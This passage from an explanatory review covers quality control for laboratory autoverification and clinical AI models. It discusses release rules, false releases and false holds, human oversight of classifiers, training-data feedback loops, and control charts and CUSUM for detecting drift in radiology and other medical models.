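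The choice of plausible range has a large effect on how many results people must review. The Croatian recommendations allow a laboratory to use the normal range, the critical limits or the 5th and 95th percentiles of its past results, among other options. As with delta checks, the percentile limits hold about 10% of results for each test by design. Ünlü Gül, Özcan and colleagues (2022), in *Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results*, evaluated 3.2 million results and found that range limits were the most common reason for a hold, at 41%.

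Running several tests on one sample also raises the chance that at least one result will be held. *Design and evaluation of a LIS-based autoverification system for coagulation assays* (2019) reports on four blood-clotting tests. In July 2017, between 92% and 94% of results passed for each test, but only 78% of samples passed as a whole. If the four tests had failed independently, 75% would have passed.

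### What the software must not release

Under the Croatian recommendations, a person must validate every critical value and report it to the doctor immediately. A critical value may be correct, but it needs a faster response than an ordinary result. If the software releases results as soon as the analyzer produces them, a failed control must stop the release, and staff must be able to halt the whole process at any time. Laboratories may also exclude groups such as newborns from automatic release.

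Mayo's laboratory also has a rule for samples that need manual treatment before measurement, such as filtration, because busy staff may forget it. The software holds these results until a technologist confirms that someone treated the sample. Darci Block, the laboratory's co-director, prefers rules that hold a result only when staff can do something about it, such as look for a clot or repeat the test. Otherwise, she said, the hold may only delay the result.

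Under the Croatian recommendations, staff test the software in two rounds before the laboratory starts using it. In the first, they enter made-up results just above, just below and exactly at each limit, along with absurd values, missing results and cases that break several rules. They record whether the software releases each one and make sure it releases no real patient's results. In the second, staff and the software each assess the same real results, and staff look closely at any that the software would release but a person would not. Staff repeat the tests after any change to the rules or analyzers, and at least once a year at first.

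Testing needs both simulation and real samples because they reveal different faults. Block told her audience that simulation can cover almost every scenario cheaply, but it leaves out the manual steps that staff must perform. It also tests only the messages that someone thought to include, which is how the Mayo software came to ignore a new instrument's hemolysis message. With real samples, the instruments generate the messages themselves, but this testing costs more, and some faults can't be reproduced on demand.

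*Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles* (2026) describes both kinds of test. In a simulation with 503 cases, the software held 307, all with the expected alerts. In a trial on 5,913 real specimens, it passed 4,540, or 76.8%. Two senior technologists reviewed a random 151 of the passed results and found none that the software should have held. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. If 2% of the passed results had needed a hold, there would still have been about a 5% chance of finding none in the sample, so the software could have wrongly passed up to about 90 results.

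### False releases and false holds

A gate can make two errors. In a false release, the software releases a result it should have held, and a doctor may act on it. In a false hold, it holds a sound result, which delays the report and takes up a technologist's time. Studies often call a false release a "false negative" because the software failed to flag a problem. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad argue that researchers should report the two rates separately because their consequences differ.

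*Combined strategy of knowledge-based rule selection and historical data percentile-based range determination* (2022) shows how reducing one type of error increases the other. An expert panel judged 20,996 reports from 20 hospitals and decided that 1,808 should not pass. The researchers then applied three sets of rules to the same reports. The original set used limits based on expert knowledge. The intermediate set replaced these limits with percentiles of one hospital's past results, and the final set also adopted that hospital's rule structure.

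| Rule set | Reports released | False releases | False holds | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.5% | 203 | 8,997 | 56.2% |
| Intermediate | 70.6% | 412 | 4,780 | 75.3% |
| Final | 73.9% | 442 | 4,119 | 78.3% |

The final set agrees with the panel far more often, yet it makes more than twice as many false releases as the original. Agreement gives both errors the same weight, so the large drop in false holds conceals the rise in false releases. To compare the sets properly, a laboratory has to give each error a cost:

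total cost = false releases × cost of a false release + false holds × cost of a false hold

Replacing the original rules with the final ones avoids 4,878 false holds but adds 239 false releases, or about 20 avoided holds for each added release. The final rules are therefore better only if one false release does less harm than 20 false holds. If a needless review takes two minutes, the laboratory saves about 40 minutes of work for each additional false release. That trade-off may be acceptable for a slightly odd cholesterol result but not for a wrong potassium result. A laboratory can therefore set stricter limits for potassium than for cholesterol.

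Even with the final rules, the panel judged three-quarters of the held reports to be false holds. The proportion was much lower in the thyroid study. After the system went into routine use, reviewers examined 381 held specimens and found that 36 (9.4%) had merely exceeded a range limit. They judged that the rest needed a repeat test or further review. Different rules and tests may explain some of the gap. The thyroid reviewers also saw only specimens that the software had already held, which may have made them readier to find a reason for the hold.

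### A faster gate with a learned model

Newer systems learn which reports to hold from past decisions. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe one that Zhu and colleagues trained on 6,382 biochemistry reports, using 38 laboratory variables and patients' demographic details. A random forest performed best, with an area under the curve of 0.985. That area is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen report that should be held above a randomly chosen one that should not. Logistic regression, which adds up the weighted effects of the variables, scored 0.742. The difference suggests that combinations of results matter more than any one value.

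In operational tests, the system passed 88.14% of reports and had a false-negative rate of 0.62%. The median time to a result fell from 89 to 68 minutes. The false-negative rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. Out of 10,000 reports, the system would release 8,814. The number released wrongly would be 62 if the rate is a share of all reports, 55 if it is a share of released reports, and at most about 7 if it is a share of reports that should have been held.

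The meaning of the 0.62% figure also depends on who decided which reports should have been held. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe the test as double-blind but do not explain how Zhu and colleagues made this reference judgment. If it was the laboratory staff's usual decision, 0.62% measures how often the model released reports that staff would have held. It would not count errors that both the staff and the model missed.

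Staff judgment is an uncertain standard for checking release rules. Ünlü Gül and colleagues compared their rules with reviewers' decisions on 328 reports and found 79% to 88% agreement. Much of that agreement would occur by chance, since two judges who each released 78% of reports at random would agree on 66% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.39 to 0.63, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When a rule and a reviewer disagree, the laboratory needs other evidence, such as a fresh sample, to find out which was right.

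### Borderline-high results for every patient

A reader of *CAP Today* described a fault that made all patients' results slightly high. The laboratory's software released these results for eight hours, and nobody in the laboratory noticed. The care staff who received them realized that something was wrong because they knew that only about 30% of their patients should have abnormal values.

For example, suppose a test's results average 100 with an SD of 10, and values above 105 count as high. About 31% of patients then have a high result. If the analyzer reads 20 units too high, the share rises to 93%. The range filter still stops only about 1 result in 1,000 if the software releases anything up to 150. A delta check that allows a change of 30 units passes any result for a patient whose true value has risen by less than 10. The sample is undamaged, the analyzer reports no fault, and each result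 is believable for the patient.

The evidence of a fault comes from the results as a group. If 30% of patients normally have high values, ten high results in a row should occur by chance about 6 times in a million. The care staff had in effect checked the whole stream of results against what they knew about their patients. As in the earlier sodium example, a running average of 20 results would cross its limit after about seven faulty ones.

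Ronald Schifman, who answered the reader's question, recommended running averages for this reason. The control filter uses only the analyzer's last control result, which may be almost 24 hours old in a laboratory that runs controls once a day. Under the Croatian recommendations, laboratories can set a time limit on that result, and any laboratory that uses running averages should make them one of the rules for release, so that an alarm stops further results from going out. Staff would still have to find and correct the results already released.

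### People who supervise a classifier

A held result usually goes to a technologist. In *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence?* (2021), Farrell tested whether a person's judgment improves on the software's, using a classifier for wrong blood in tube. Fifty-one laboratory workers in New South Wales each reviewed ten pairs of results for six chemistry tests. For each pair, they saw the model's prediction and its confidence, then made the final decision. They knew the model was about 92% accurate.

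| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with the model | 81.2% | 73.7% | 88.6% |
| Model alone | 92.5% | 90.6% | 94.5% |

Staff without the model reached 77.8% in Farrell's earlier *Identifying mislabelled samples* (2021), and the difference from 81.2% could be due to chance. AHRQ PSNet's *Machine learning models outperform manual result review* summarizes a finding that models also did better than staff on blood counts.

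The model was wrong on 38 of the 510 pairs, and staff corrected only 8 of those errors. Their overall accuracy implies that they also overruled about 66 correct predictions, so about nine in ten of their changes made the decision worse. Farrell divided the pairs into five groups by the model's confidence and found that staff reduced accuracy in every group. Sending only the uncertain cases to a person, a common proposal for AI systems, would therefore not have helped here.

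Explaining a model's predictions may not make people trust it more. In *Explainability does not improve biochemistry staff trust in artificial intelligence-based decision support* (2022), Farrell gave half of the volunteers an explanation with each prediction. Across 1,590 sets of results, volunteers given explanations agreed with the model 83.3% of the time, compared with 81.8% for the others, a difference well within chance. Accuracy did not differ detectably either.

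Half of the pairs in these experiments were false, far more than in a working laboratory, and this is a serious limitation. People who expect errors to be rare would probably overrule fewer "no error" predictions, which would reduce false alarms but might also make them miss more swaps. The experiments cannot show how large either effect would be. Farrell adds that the volunteers had no training with the model and some may have treated the task as a contest against it.

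The volunteers also had little information that the model lacked. In real work, a technologist can examine the label, ask the ward how the sample was taken or order a blood group test. Farrell therefore wants staff to investigate the model's flags, as his group did in its live trial, instead of judging the same numbers a second time. That trial had a realistic error rate, but it did not repeat the comparison because no reviewers could overrule the model.

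*Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (2025) describes a more recent system, used in a laboratory that looks for leukemia cells remaining after treatment. A technologist reviews the neural network's output, and average analysis time fell from 10.5 to 4.2 minutes. To look for missed cases, three senior workers who had not taken part in the original reviews reanalyzed 84 results reported as negative and found one error. Farrell's live trial did not include a check of unflagged results. The 2025 study did not test the network without a reviewer, so it cannot show how much the technologists contributed.

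### When reviewed decisions become training data

A laboratory can also have a person and a model interpret the same data separately, then compare their answers. *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Analyzing Kidney Stone Composition*, a commentary, describes how Day and colleagues did this at Mayo. A technologist identified the minerals in each stone from its infrared spectrum, and a model interpreted the same spectrum. Twice a week, software listed the cases where the two differed, and another technologist decided which was right. In a year covering 81,517 spectra, the laboratory revised reports at about eight times the previous year's rate. The comparison could not reveal cases where the technologist and the model made the same mistake.

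Success of this kind can make the next model harder to train. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that Day and colleagues found a feedback loop in an AI system already in clinical use, probably the same one. The model had influenced people's classifications, which were then used to retrain it and affected how well the updated model appeared to perform.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 results and gets 50 wrong. Reviewers correct 10 of these errors and accept the other 40, which is about the proportion in Farrell's experiment. For simplicity, suppose they also accept all the correct predictions. Of the 1,000 reviewed labels, 40 now repeat the model's errors. Measured against these labels, the old model scores 99%, although its true accuracy is 95%. A perfect new model would score only 96%, because it would disagree with the 40 wrong labels. A laboratory relying on these scores would keep the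 worse model, and a model retrained on these labels would learn the same mistakes.

A related problem arises when predictions change what happens to patients. If a model predicts that a patient may die and doctors prevent the death, the record shows a high-risk patient who survived. A new model trained on such records may learn that the warning signs are harmless. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarizes a simulation in which one hospital model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining. In another scenario, a model that predicted deaths lost 8% to 15% of its specificity after a different model, for kidney injury, had been in use. A laboratory could therefore damage one model's training data by using a different model.

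Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad suggest testing later versions on independent data that people have reviewed. The reviewers must not see the model's prediction first, or their labels won't be independent. A laboratory could set aside a small random share of results for such blind review, including some that the software would release. For all other results, it could store the model's prediction, the reviewer's first judgment and the final decision separately. The researchers who ran the hospital simulation also recommend recording how and when predictions influence decisions, because most proposed remedies depend on that information.

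## Control charts on the images fed to radiology AI

A model that sorts chest X-rays into healthy and abnormal will also produce an answer for a knee X-ray. Such mistakes could happen in practice because CT exams often carry wrong labels, and software may use those labels to choose a model's inputs. In 2022, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* proposed that hospitals monitor AI models with control charts and look for the root cause after each alarm. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, applied control charts to radiology images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. They used one chart to flag single out-of-distribution (OOD) images and another to watch for drift in the daily average.

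### From an image to a point on a chart

A control sample gives one number, but an image contains thousands of pixels. Zamzmi and colleagues found that simple summaries, such as average brightness, could not separate chest X-rays from other medical images. They therefore used a neural network to turn each image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes patterns in the image. They averaged the vectors of the training images and compared each new image with that average through cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors:

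similarity = (v · a) / (‖v‖ × ‖a‖)

Here v is the new image's vector, a is the training average, and ‖v‖ and ‖a‖ are their lengths. If a is (3, 4) and v is (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. If v is (4, −3), the similarity is 0. The chart flags any new image whose similarity is more than 3 standard deviations (SD) from the training images' mean similarity. With a mean of 0.95 and an SD of 0.02, the lower limit would be 0.89, so the chart would flag the second image but not the first. The researchers also tried the Mahalanobis distance instead of cosine similarity and got broadly similar results.

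The study tested the method on three tasks. In the CT task, the expected images were axial slices, which cut across the body horizontally, and the anomalous ones were vertical slices, running front to back or side to side. In the other two, the expected images were adult chest X-rays, and the anomalous ones were other kinds of medical image or children's chest X-rays. The table compares the results with those of one-class classification, an existing method that learns a boundary around the expected images.

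| Anomalous images | Sensitivity, chart | Specificity, chart | Sensitivity, one-class | Specificity, one-class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-axial CT slices | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.872 | 0.924 |
| Non-chest images | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.907 | 0.962 |
| Child chest X-rays | 0.854 | 0.851 | 0.685 | 0.834 |

The CT specificity of 0.884 may be too high, because the article's text gives 0.848, as does the table in the preprint, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024). The false alarm rate was therefore either 12% or 15%.

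The researchers trained the CT detector's network on labeled axial and non-axial slices, so it had already seen the kind of anomaly it was meant to find. A hospital might not have such examples. For the chest X-rays, they trained the network only to tell healthy patients from sick ones, using no anomalous images. The 98.4% sensitivity for non-chest images is therefore better evidence that the method can catch unforeseen anomalies, although an ultrasound image or a bone X-ray looks very different from a chest X-ray.

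The choice of features matters more than the 3 SD limit. The researchers also tried an autoencoder, a network that learns without labels by compressing and reconstructing images. With its features, the chart caught 91.2% of non-chest images but only 1.4% of non-axial CT slices. It also flagged 1.1% of the axial slices, so it hardly distinguished the two. A hospital that looked only at the low false alarm rate would have missed this failure.

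### A cumulative sum for the daily average

A few more wrong images a day may not move the daily average beyond 3 SD. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), which laboratories rarely use for control samples, can reveal such small shifts by adding them up. Let x_i be the average similarity on day i and μ₀ its usual mean. The chart keeps one sum for upward shifts and one for downward shifts:

S⁺_i = max(0, S⁺_{i−1} + x_i − μ₀ − k)

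S⁻_i = min(0, S⁻_{i−1} + x_i − μ₀ + k)

The allowance k, usually 0.5 SD, keeps ordinary variation from building up. The chart signals when S⁺ rises above h or S⁻ falls below −h, where h is usually 4 SD. The article prints the second condition as S⁻ > h, which must be a mistake, since S⁻ can never be above zero. A chart using that condition would never signal a fall in similarity, which is what anomalous images cause. Zamzmi and colleagues' preprint defines the downward sum as a positive number, so its condition is correct.

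The table runs both sums on an invented series, with all values in SD. After day 4, the true average falls by 1.5 SD.

| Day | Deviation from usual mean | S⁺ | S⁻ | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.3 | No |
| 3 | +0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | No |
| 4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 5 | −1.4 | 0 | −0.9 | No |
| 6 | −2.1 | 0 | −2.5 | No |
| 7 | −0.9 | 0 | −2.9 | No |
| 8 | −1.8 | 0 | −4.2 | Yes |

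The CUSUM signals four days after the change, although no single day's value comes near 3 SD. A chart with 3 SD limits would take 15 days on average to detect a shift of this size. However, the CUSUM gives more false alarms. If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, the CUSUM gives one about every 168 days with these settings, compared with one every 370 days for 3 SD limits.

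In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, also largely from the FDA, measured how k and h affect this tradeoff. They charted the specificity of a model that looks for breast cancer on mammograms. In each of 1,000 simulations, the model read 100 cancer-free exams a day for 60 days, then exams treated with a noise-reducing filter for another 60. The filter raised specificity from 0.837 to 0.876, a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations.

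| k (SD) | h (SD) | Average delay (days) | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 | 285 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 | 990 |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 | 14,979 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 | No false alarms |

Raising h from 4 to 5 adds one day of delay and makes false alarms less than a third as frequent. The figure of 14,979 days is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from about four false alarms in roughly 60,000 simulated days.

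Charting specificity requires someone to know which patients are free of cancer. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* by charting the share of exams that the model classifies as negative. The chart detected a shift of 1.5 SD within five days on average and went 293 days between false alarms. But the share can also change because the patients change, as a laboratory's running averages can. To choose its own settings, a hospital can use the software described in the FDA's *AIM-CU documentation*. The user enters an acceptable false alarm rate, and the software calculates the CUSUM settings and estimates how long a given shift would take to detect.

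### Finding a few wrong images among a hundred

Zamzmi and colleagues tested the charts on simulated streams of 100 images a day for 60 days. In the CT stream, 0 to 1% of the slices were non-axial in the first month and 3 to 5% in the second. The CUSUM signaled two days after the change. The chart of daily averages with 3 SD limits signaled on day 34, and most later points were just inside the lower limit.

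This is weaker evidence for the CUSUM than it seems. The change came on day 31, so the 3 SD chart was only a day or so slower. The preprint's CUSUM for the CT stream used k = 0.10 and had a delay of two days, which rose to four with the customary k = 0.5. The preprint's 3 SD chart signaled on day 37. The CUSUM's clearer advantage is that its sum kept falling after the first signal, whereas staff might have dismissed a single point outside the 3 SD limits once values returned to the acceptable range.

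For non-chest images, the CUSUM signaled on the day of the change, while the daily averages approached the 3 SD limit but didn't clearly show the shift. When child X-rays entered the adult stream, the CUSUM signaled within a day, but it had also given false alarms before the change. The researchers suggest that X-rays of older children look much like those of adults, which would make the change harder to detect but doesn't explain the earlier false alarms.

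The CT and non-chest streams had no reported false alarms of this kind, but the month before the change was too short to establish a low rate. A month could still pass without a false alarm if they occurred every ten days on average.

How far a few anomalous images move the daily average depends on how different they are and how many images arrive. Suppose the similarity of an anomalous image is d SD below that of a sound one, where the SD refers to single images. If the share of anomalous images rises by Δp and the day has n images, the average falls by:

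shift = Δp × d × √n

The shift is measured in SDs of the daily average, which are smaller than the SD of single images by a factor of √n, where n is the number of images a day. In the CT stream, the share rose from about 0.5% to 4%, an increase of 0.035. With 100 images a day and a d of 5, the shift is 0.035 × 5 × 10, or 1.75 SD, which a CUSUM detects in a few days. With 25 images a day, it is only about 0.9 SD. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* tested drift detectors on the appearance of COVID-19 in X-rays and on artificial changes, and also found that detection depends heavily on sample size.

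The formula also shows why the two charts need separate limits. The article describes a single 3 SD range for both individual images and a day's batch. If a hospital applied the range for single images to averages of 100 images, the limits would be 30 of the averages' own SDs from their mean, and almost no average would cross them.

### Forty times the expected false alarms

If similarities followed a normal distribution with the assumed mean and SD, 3 SD limits would flag 0.27% of sound images. The CT detector flagged 11.6% of them, about 43 times as many. The table shows the positive predictive value (PPV) calculated for the shares of anomalous images in the CT simulation, about 0.5% before the change and 4% after it.

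| Anomalous images | False alarm rate | PPV at 0.5% | PPV at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-axial CT slices | 11.6% | 4% | 26% |
| Non-chest images | 0.9% | 35% | 82% |
| Child chest X-rays | 14.9% | 3% | 19% |

Before the change, a reviewer of the CT flags would see about 12 false alarms a day and one true detection every two days. If the detector had kept its sensitivity at the expected false alarm rate of 0.27%, its PPV would have been 65%. The article emphasizes that the chart is more sensitive than one-class classification, but for CT slices one-class classification has a slightly higher PPV, about 5%, because it is more specific.

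Zamzmi and colleagues calculated the limits from the network's training images, which probably caused some of the extra false alarms. A network tends to fit its training images more closely than new ones, so the similarities of training images vary less. If the similarities of new axial slices varied 1.9 times as much, limits set at 3 SD would be at only 1.6 SD for the new slices and would flag about 12% of them. Cosine similarity also cannot exceed 1, so its distribution may have a long tail on the low side, unlike a normal distribution.

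Laboratories avoid the first problem by calculating limits from their own measurements, taken while the analyzer is working properly. A hospital could do the same with recent images that staff have checked and found sound, and set the limit at the percentile that gives an acceptable number of flags. Someone still has to choose the reference images and the number of SDs, although Zamzmi and colleagues argue that charts remove human judgment from the choice of threshold.

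In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) reduced 898 chest X-rays from a British hospital trust to feature vectors and measured how unusual each was with a statistic closely related to the Mahalanobis distance. They set the threshold by repeatedly resampling these same local X-rays, so that slightly under 10% would exceed it. It flagged 78 (8.7%), and 90% of these had real quality issues, mostly poor positioning.

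That PPV is far higher than in the CT task, largely because the researchers counted more things as anomalous. They included implants and medical devices, even though a pacemaker is no reason to repeat an X-ray. They also deliberately included X-rays with visible artifacts in the sample. Since the threshold fixed the share of X-rays flagged in advance, the 8.7% is not an estimate of how many were bad.

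Drift detectors can also give more or fewer false alarms than expected. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) drew daily batches of records from an unchanging set of census data with 14 features. The population stability index, which compares how values fall into ten bins, gave false alarms on 29 of 30 days with 100 records a day, but on only 1.6 days on average with 200. Its usual threshold isn't adjusted for batch size, although small batches differ more by chance. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave fewer false alarms than expected, on 0.2 of 30 days, or less than 1%, at a nominal rate of 5%.

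*KAISEN* (2026) found that CUSUM thresholds do not transfer reliably between patient groups. In 48 runs across three cohorts, using models that predict clinical risk, a threshold of 6 SD produced 27 false alarms, all in one cohort. Seven of the eight missed changes were in another cohort. The paper therefore recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate in advance and calibrating the chart on data from the population where the model will run, rather than using a default threshold.

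### An alarm does not explain the change

Zamzmi and colleagues caution that their CUSUM chart cannot show whether the children's ages caused its alarm. The child X-rays came from a separate dataset, so they may also have differed in scanner, site or technique. In another experiment, the researchers set the limits on one American collection of chest X-rays and tested images from a Spanish hospital. The chart flagged 85.2% of the Spanish images, almost the same share as for the child X-rays. It may therefore have responded to the different source of the child X-rays as much as to the children's ages.

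A change in the images may also make no difference to the model's answers. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with two chest X-ray models. The last layer of such a model calculates each output as a weighted sum of the features. If an output is 2f₁ + f₂, adding 1 to f₁ and subtracting 2 from f₂ leaves it unchanged. The researchers made six changes of this kind that left every output the same. A monitor of the features signaled all six times, and a monitor of the outputs never did.

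They also altered real X-rays in 30 ways, such as by adding blur or noise. The feature monitor signaled in 97% of the tests and the output monitor in 52%. Changes in the model's average predicted probability best indicated whether those probabilities had become less accurate, but a feature measure better predicted a loss in the model's ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones. The two models had missed the researchers' own quality standard, but the feature and output alarms also differed in two better models.

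A feature alarm is therefore a reason to check the scanner, the software settings and the source of the images, but it is not enough to justify switching off the model. To decide whether to do that, the hospital needs evidence about the model's outputs and, where possible, confirmed diagnoses.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a real but harmless drift in a model's inputs. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organization, used a model with 48 input features to predict which chronically ill patients would need hospital care. In mid-2023, its input monitor detected a shift in patients' latest results for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that leaks from burst red blood cells. This input had little influence on the prediction, but a similar shift in a more important input could have changed patients' risk scores.

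### Six months of corrected contours

The FDA group's streams were simulated, and nobody had to respond to the alarms. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* (van Acht, van Gruijthuijsen and colleagues, 2025) describes control charts used in a working radiotherapy department in Eindhoven, where a model outlines organs and treatment targets on patients' scans and staff correct the outlines before treatment. The software saved each outline before and after correction and calculated four measures of the difference. The charts therefore tracked the model's outputs, and a point outside the limits meant an unusually large or small correction rather than an anomalous scan.

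The limits came from these routine corrections, because data from the tests before deployment did not represent daily practice. The limits were 2 SD from the mean, or the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles where the data were not normally distributed. An outline counted as an outlier if at least three of the four measures were outside their limits. For any one measure, nine consecutive values on the same side of the target signaled a shift, and six consecutive rises or falls signaled a drift.

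In six months, the charts covered 3,093 outlines and flagged 93 outliers, 16 shifts and 1 drift. Percentile limits largely fix the share of outliers in advance, so the agreement between the observed 3.0% and the 4.6% expected outside 2 SD limits is not evidence of accuracy. Staff reviewed all 93 outliers and found that 12 (13%) were human errors. The rest included unusual anatomy, such as fluid in the lungs.

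Four of the 16 shifts involved the humerus, the upper arm bone, and all four came after a software upgrade. The moving average also went outside its limits, and staff had independently noticed that the model was drawing this bone worse. Together, these findings are good evidence of a real fault, although the charts may not have detected it before the staff did.

Chance may explain the other 12 shifts, which were temporary and stayed within the limits. If values fall above or below the target at random, a run of nine on one side occurs about once in 512 values, or about six times in 3,093 outlines for each measure. Four measures would give about 24 such runs, but the expected number is lower because the measures are related and the researchers allowed a small tolerance around the target. They did not test the charts' sensitivity or specificity.

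A chart of corrections also depends on how willing staff are to correct the model. If they begin to accept poor outlines, the corrections shrink and the model appears to improve. Luis and colleagues found a possible sign of this in a simulated reading exercise. Readers' agreement with chest X-ray software rose from about 71% to 83% over ten sessions at one of two hospital trusts, but not at the other. Without confirmed diagnoses, the researchers could not tell whether the readers had become too trusting or had learned when the software was right.

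Van Acht and colleagues suggest charting each user's corrections separately, which could reveal a person who has stopped making them. They also say departments should regularly test such models on a fixed group of patients. Scans with agreed outlines would work like a control sample, showing whether an upgrade had changed the model regardless of how staff correct its daily work.

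## Running clinical AI under a laboratory quality program

In June 2026, van Rossum, who had evaluated running averages at the Netherlands Cancer Institute, and colleagues published a method for testing a clinical model on fixed cases. Van Acht and colleagues had also suggested this kind of testing. The model, mSTOP, predicts early in treatment which patients with non-small cell lung cancer will not respond to immunotherapy. Omnicuris, a medical education platform, says the method imitates the quality control that laboratories use for routine tests.

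### Fixed test cases for a lung cancer model

mSTOP appears to be a successor to STOP, which van Rossum also helped develop. In van Delft, Schuurbiers and colleagues' *Tumour markers in lung cancer*, the developers explain that STOP identifies patients who will get no lasting benefit, as early as six weeks after treatment begins. Koffijberg, IJzerman and colleagues, in *External validation of a serum tumor marker algorithm*, tested STOP on 242 patients, using three tumor markers in the blood: CYFRA, CEA and NSE. A wrong prediction from such a model could lead a doctor to stop a treatment that is working.

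The mSTOP team took a set of patient scenarios from the study that first validated the model, so the correct inputs and outputs are known. Software runs the scenarios automatically and compares both the current inputs and the current outputs with the known ones, which helps to locate a fault. For example, if a scenario has an NSE of 15 µg/L but the model receives 0.015 because a data link now sends the value in mg/L, the input comparison points to the link. If the inputs match but the prediction differs, the fault is in the model or the software around it.

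Unlike an analyzer, a model with fixed parameters normally gives the same output for the same input, apart from rounding. The limits can therefore be very tight, and false alarms should be rare. The drawback is that repeating a scenario adds no information unless something has changed. If a fault affects a share f of patients and the laboratory runs k scenarios chosen at random, the chance that at least one reveals it is:

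1 − (1 − f)^k

If a fault affects 5% of patients, 20 scenarios have a 64% chance of revealing it, and the laboratory would need 59 for a 95% chance. Repeating the same 20 every day doesn't raise that chance. Choosing scenarios deliberately, with values near the model's cutoff or with a marker missing, is more efficient, as the Croatian recommendations do for autoverification rules.

The table applies the same reasoning to six possible faults.

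| Fault | Would fixed scenarios reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A software update alters the model | Yes, if it changes the output of at least one scenario |
| A data link changes a marker's unit | Yes, if the scenarios pass through that link |
| An update breaks the handling of missing markers | Only if a scenario has a missing marker |
| The analyzer reads NSE 20% too high | No, because the scenarios use stored values |
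| A tube holds another patient's blood | No, for the same reason |
| A new treatment changes which patients respond | No, because the expected outputs come from the original study |

The fourth fault resembles a real one that Su and colleagues found, in which delayed processing caused falsely high results for the tumor marker NSE. If a hospital running STOP had received those results, every fixed scenario could have passed that day while the model made predictions from bad data. A delta check might not have helped much either, since a growing tumor can also raise NSE. The scenarios test the model and its data links, so the hospital still needs separate checks on patients' test results.

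### Treating a model like an analyzer

Caitlin Raymond, a pathologist at the University of Wisconsin, wants hospitals to extend laboratory practice to all clinical AI. Raymond (2026) argues in *Who's Running QC on Artificial Intelligence?* that most hospitals wrongly treat a model as an information technology project, like a new module in the electronic record. A model is more like a diagnostic test because its output is a claim about a patient, for example that the risk of sepsis is high. A record system stores information, and its failures are usually visible, such as an empty field.

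Before a laboratory uses a new analyzer, staff measure its accuracy, run it alongside the existing method and find out when it is unreliable. They then measure controls every morning and revalidate the analyzer when a new lot of reagent arrives. Raymond wants the same checks for models, along with limits that trigger a review or withdrawal and a named person who is accountable. Like a new lot of reagent, a software upgrade can suddenly change a model's results, as the radiotherapy department in Eindhoven found.

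The Association for Diagnostics and Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) makes a similar case to policymakers in *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*. It recommends that each hospital define a model's purpose, then verify and validate the model. Verification checks whether the model meets its stated specifications, and validation checks whether it works well enough for its purpose with the hospital's own patients. The hospital should keep monitoring the model afterwards, and should scrutinize a model that guides treatment more closely than one that schedules appointments.

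Two of ADLM's proposals go beyond what a single hospital can do. One is an external program like the proficiency tests in which laboratories measure samples from an outside body. If hospitals ran the same cases through their models, any hospital whose answers differed from the rest would have reason to check for a local fault. The other is to make different laboratories' results comparable. If two laboratories' methods give different values for the same blood, a model trained on one laboratory's results may wrongly indicate illness when given the other's.

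ADLM represents the profession that would gain influence under this plan, and it bases its case more on the similarity of the tasks than on evidence that laboratory-style oversight of AI prevents harm. The recommendations also do not specify how much a model's performance may decline before it becomes unacceptable. Raymond acknowledges that the analogy is also weak because a doctor can question an analyzer's result or repeat the test, while an AI system can give a wrong answer in fluent, confident prose that is hard to challenge.

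### Twice-weekly checks at the Mayo Clinic

The Mayo Clinic has run a monitoring program for Control Tower, a model that predicts which hospital patients need palliative care. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of experience with the program. The model uses 126 inputs and makes about 80,000 predictions a day. Four data scientists take month-long turns checking a set of charts every Monday and Thursday. Each check takes 5 to 10 minutes if nothing is wrong, which adds up to about 9 to 17 hours a year for one model.

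The charts compare the past two weeks with the training data. They cover the predicted probabilities, the distribution of each input, the share of missing values and the number of predictions per day. The software also ranks the inputs by their influence on the model, so staff can deal first with changes that are likely to matter.

These checks revealed a gradual fall in the number of troponin tests reaching the model. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for troponin that was absent from the training data, so the model no longer received some results. The team fixed this by linking the new code to the model's troponin input. Fixed test cases could easily have missed the fault, because a stored scenario with the old code would have continued to pass. Many hospital patients have no troponin test, so no single patient's record would have looked anomalous, and the fault was visible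 only as drift.

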